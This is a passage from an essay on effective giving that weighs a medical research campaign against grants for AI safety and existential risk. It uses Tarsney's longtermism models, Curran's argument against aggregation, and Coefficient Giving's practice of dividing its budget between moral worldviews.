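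The result stays the same even if the campaign is ten times as likely to succeed. The changes that do reverse it all alter either an effect on existential risk or the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. One of these changes depends on a moral question, whether to count people who don't yet exist, and the others depend on facts.

The effect of a grant on existential risk is also the number people know least about. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares published estimates of what $1 million could achieve. Scaled up to $100 million, the lowest estimate, from a study of biosecurity spending, is a risk reduction of about 6 in a trillion. The highest, for work on extinction risk in general, is one in 100,000. The highest is more than a million times the lowest, and the break-even reduction of 2 in a billion lies between them.

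### When later events undo the good

The million-year example assumes that preventing a catastrophe now still makes a difference hundreds of thousands of years later. Tarsney tests what happens to the case for longtermism if later events may cancel that difference.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes produce 10,000 years of healthy life at a cost of $100 each, which matches Coefficient Giving's bar. Work on existential risk slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

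If the work succeeds, its benefit lasts until a later event cancels it, which Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. For example, humanity might survive this millennium and then destroy itself in a later war, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to take its place. After either event, the earlier rescue no longer affects whether a civilisation exists. If these events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that the benefit remains after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The rate *r* therefore works like a discount rate, although Tarsney gives future lives their full weight.

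In his simpler model, people stay in the solar system and each year of civilisation is worth the same amount, *v*. If the future is long enough, then approximately

Value of the work = *p* × *v* ÷ *r*

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival. Tarsney chooses a very low *p*. He assumes that if everyone alive worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, humanity's chance would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 in 100 trillion. With *v* at six billion years of healthy life, each year that the benefit lasts adds only 0.00012 such years. It would take about 83 million years to match the public health programmes. Nullifying events must therefore be rarer than one in 83 million years, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

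Existential-risk work does much better if people settle space. In Tarsney's other model, they set out in the year 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so the total value grows with roughly the fourth power of how long the benefit lasts. Making nullifying events ten times rarer can therefore multiply the total value by 10,000. In this model, existential-risk work beats public health if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years.

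Less pessimistic inputs also favour existential-risk work. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually holds 100 times as much welfare as today, it wins even without space settlement, as long as nullifying events happen less than about once every 170 years.

The AI grant's effect per dollar in the worked example is about 75,000 times Tarsney's lower bound. Its benefit must last about 15,000 years on average to be worth more than the campaign's eight days. If nullifying events, which would end that benefit, happen more often than about once every 15,000 years, the campaign is the better choice.

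Tarsney's models leave out advancements, so they do not show how the campaign's benefits would fade. The main danger is that other researchers, or AI, erase medicine's lead.

### Relying on tiny probabilities

Nobody knows how often nullifying events will happen, so Tarsney also calculates how modest uncertainty affects the comparison. He gives space settlement a one-in-1,000 chance and, if it happens, a one-in-1,000 chance that nullifying events occur no more than once in a million years. These two possibilities alone make existential-risk work worth at least 47 times as much as public health. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that future people surround stars with computers that run happy minds raises the ratio to more than 100 billion.

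Longtermism wins easily on these figures, but Tarsney is uneasy because almost all the value could come from a chain of assumptions with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide what to do. One reviewer of the paper thought the chance of such star-sized computers might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, an estimate Tarsney considers overconfident.

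To measure how much a decision depends on extreme outcomes, Tarsney suggests removing the best and worst ones until the choice changes. If the choice changes after removing outcomes with a total probability of only 10⁻¹⁸, the decision depends on extremely unlikely outcomes. If $1 million lowers existential risk by one in ten million and space settlement is likely, that total might be 10⁻⁸ or more. Such cases are borderline under Tarsney's own theory of when people may ignore small chances.

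The AI grant has about a one-in-seven-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the campaign has a one-in-twenty chance of success. A donor who ignored every chance below one in a million would fund the campaign. But this rule gives odd results when many donors face the same choice. If 100 donors each made such a grant, together they would lower the risk by 1.5 in 100,000. Under the rule, none of them would make the grant, yet one donor with $10 billion could fund all 100.

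Some funders openly accept a low chance of success. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained its early interest in AI safety by saying, "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But an unlikely project still needs good evidence that it could work, because a donor can invent an enormous payoff for almost any project.

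### If nobody can predict the far future

A more basic worry, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that we have no idea whether either option makes the far future better or worse. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political forecasts fell towards chance, but stayed above it, about five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead, so nobody can check how well people predict that far out.

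Lundgren and Kudlek add, in the article Tristan D summarised, that technology changes what people value. Contraceptives, for example, helped change attitudes to sexual freedom. Predicting the effects of a new medicine in 10,000 years would therefore require predicting people's values as well as their health.

The worry affects the worked example most where there are good arguments on both sides. The campaign might speed up a dangerous discovery or a vaccine. A donor who can't say which is more likely may have estimates ranging from minus six to plus 23 days, with no reason to pick one. The range for the AI grant could also run from harm to benefit, since safety research may speed up AI. If the donor will choose an option only when it is better across the whole range, the calculation may not favour either. Tarsney avoids this problem by assuming that people can give each possibility a precise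 probability.

Saving a child with a bednet also has unforeseeable later effects, so a donor who looks only at near-term health still faces the difficulty. If the donor ignores those effects but rejects a grant for AI research because its effects are unknown, they must explain why they treat the two differently.

In the discussion of Tristan D's post, Ord replied that we can still give future people things they will need whatever their values, such as a chance to exist and a civilisation that has not collapsed. He compared this to foreign aid, where donors often send basic goods because the recipients know best how to use them. Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that aid workers can visit a distant country and see what people need. Ord's reply applies better to extinction, whose effects are easy to predict, than to the wider effects of medical research. But it does not show that a particular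 AI grant makes extinction less likely.

Lundgren and Kudlek also argue that thinking about the far future does not change real decisions, because near-term benefits already justify whatever is good for the far future. The worked example is a counterexample. If an AI grant lowers existential risk by more than 2 in a billion but less than 8 in a million, the campaign does more good for people alive now and the AI grant does more good over a million years, so a donor has to decide how much the far future matters.

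### Ten patients and a hundred million people

All of these calculations add up small benefits to many people. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) asks whether this is morally permissible when some people need help much more urgently. In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, which would halve each person's one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

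The research saves 50 lives on average, five times as many as the treatment. But the treatment would almost certainly save each patient, whereas the research raises each citizen's chance of survival by only five in ten million. Curran argues that anyone sceptical of adding up small claims should say that Arthur must treat the patients.

She explains the scepticism with an example about a train. An unconscious man lies on the track, and a bystander can stop the train, which would make all the passengers late. Most people think the bystander must stop it however many passengers there are. If we could add up their inconvenience, a long enough train would justify letting the man die. But no passenger suffers the total delay, and each would lose far less than he would.

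On some anti-aggregative views, we should compare people one at a time and help whoever has the strongest claim, which favours the patients. More moderate views allow weaker claims to be added together if each is serious enough. Saving ten people from paralysis could then outweigh saving one from death, because paralysis is also a terrible harm.

Curran adapts a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to judge which claims are serious enough. A smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person could permissibly let someone else suffer the larger harm to avoid suffering the smaller one. If a man sees a child choking across a road, most people think he has to go and help, even if he runs a tiny risk of being hit and killed. His risk therefore does not count against the child's large risk of death, and Curran concludes that the citizens' tiny risks likewise do not count against the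 patients' near-certain deaths.

A longtermist could reply that the citizens' claims look stronger if we consider the people who will actually die. If each citizen faced a separate risk, about 50 more of them would die without the research, and Arthur could point to those deaths to justify his choice to the patients. But an AI catastrophe would kill either all of the citizens or none of them. The research has a 99.99995% chance of making no difference to anyone, so Arthur should expect to let ten people die without saving anyone.

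Comparing the size of the harms first and allowing for their probabilities afterwards would not help. The citizens' claims could then add up, because they would be facing death just like the patients, but Curran points out that the same method would forbid a new flight path that saved many travellers hours if it created even a minute risk of a plane falling on one islander. A high original danger makes no difference either, because each person gains only the reduction in risk, which is still tiny. Curran makes an exception for actions with a fairly certain effect on the future, such as leaving money in trust, and accepts that people who would otherwise be very badly off may have stronger claims.

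The argument would only partly support the medical campaign in the worked example. If the campaign succeeds, some people will live because a drug arrived half a year earlier, and a 5% chance of rescue gives them a much stronger claim than anyone gets from the AI grant. But nobody knows yet who those people are. Any particular person alive today has only a small chance of being one of them, so the campaign's claims are also weak when judged by each person's chance of benefiting. The argument is strongest for treating people who are already ill.

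Curran's argument may also rule out too much. She acknowledges that anti-aggregative views might condemn government spending to guard against rare natural disasters. She finds it plausible both that the bystander must save the man on the track and that we may work to prevent catastrophes, but suspects that no consistent moral theory allows both. Her argument applies to duties to help others, so it does not rule out preventing extinction for our own sake.

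### Dividing a budget between moral views

A donor who finds both Curran's view and longtermism plausible could divide the money, as Coefficient Giving does on a large scale. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four broad outlooks that guide its grants: improving health and wellbeing now, preventing global catastrophes, speeding up science and technology, and including animals. Medical research can fit the first and third, and AI risk work the second.

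The foundation is increasing its spending on both causes. In July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, after deciding to accept less cost-effective grants than before. It expects to commit about as much to AI safety in 2026, and its biosecurity grants have already passed $150 million, up from $65 million in 2025. It has also funded medical research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, which countries are now giving to children, among its main successes.

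The foundation calls the $1 billion for health a one-off surge. It expects other donors to bring much more money in the coming years, and wants charities to be ready to use it. It also wants to hurry because health aid will be less necessary later if advanced AI goes well and makes the world much richer, so a fixed sum does more good now. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) admits that the money expected from other donors depends on some very volatile assets and may never arrive.

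Dalva disagreed with the decision, arguing on an online forum that AI safety and biosecurity, among other causes, would bring a much higher return over ten years than global health. Someone pointed out in reply that the foundation has far more than $1 billion to give away, so this money may not have come at the expense of AI work. But Berger's letter says the foundation still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions" between worldviews.

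The foundation divides its budget mainly because moral views may have no common scale. Someone who cares most about people alive today and someone who adds up welfare over millions of years disagree about what counts as good, and more evidence won't settle that. The foundation therefore gives each worldview a share of the money that reflects how credible it finds that view. It accepts that this will not maximise the good by any single standard.

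Putting both views on a common scale would give a very different result. Suppose the donor in the worked example is unsure whether to count only people alive now or everyone in the million-year future, and averages the two answers, weighting each by how plausible the view seems. The AI grant does so much better on the second view that it wins if the donor gives that view more than about a one-in-5,000 chance of being right. Tarsney notes that philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way. A donor who divides the budget between the views avoids spending it all according to the one with the largest numbers, but needs some other way to set the shares.

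Some projects serve more than one view. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 2026 on global health in an era of transformative AI, with $10 million to $30 million available. Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) lists, as one example, building clinical-trial and regulatory systems in poorer countries before AI-enabled treatments outpace them. That project would fit the case for trial reform.

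### Why a longtermist might not split

A donor who has settled on longtermism has less reason to divide their money. In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg argued that people should give to a single cause, especially when their gifts are small compared with what the cause needs. If your first $100 does more good at one charity than at another, your next $100 should go to the same place, because the first gift was too small to change which charity needs money more.

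Investors spread their money because losing everything would be disastrous for them. But Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that we should not avoid risk in this way when choosing between gambles that affect other people's welfare. On this view, we should do as much good as we can on average, which in simple cases means giving to one charity.

Doubt about the facts does little to change this comparison. Suppose the donor thinks the AI grant might be worth 1.5 years of present world welfare or might achieve nothing. The grant is still worth more on average than the campaign if it has more than a 1.5% chance of working as estimated. The donor would prefer the campaign only if they were very sceptical about the grant or thought it might do serious harm.

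A large donor has a better reason to split its money, because the best opportunities run out. But if each doubling of AI safety's budget removes the same share of the risk, annual spending in the field would have to grow from $1.8 billion to about $120 billion before another $100 million did less good than the campaign. On those figures, even Coefficient Giving would have no longtermist reason to fund the campaign. If AI grants achieve only a hundredth as much as the example assumes, the campaign is already slightly better, and a large donor might reasonably fund both as returns fall.

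Coefficient Giving itself says that smaller donors, or those confident in one worldview, can sensibly concentrate on one area. So can someone who wants society as a whole to support several causes, because, as *The Train to Crazy Town* points out, giving everything to the most neglected of those causes may best balance what everyone else funds.
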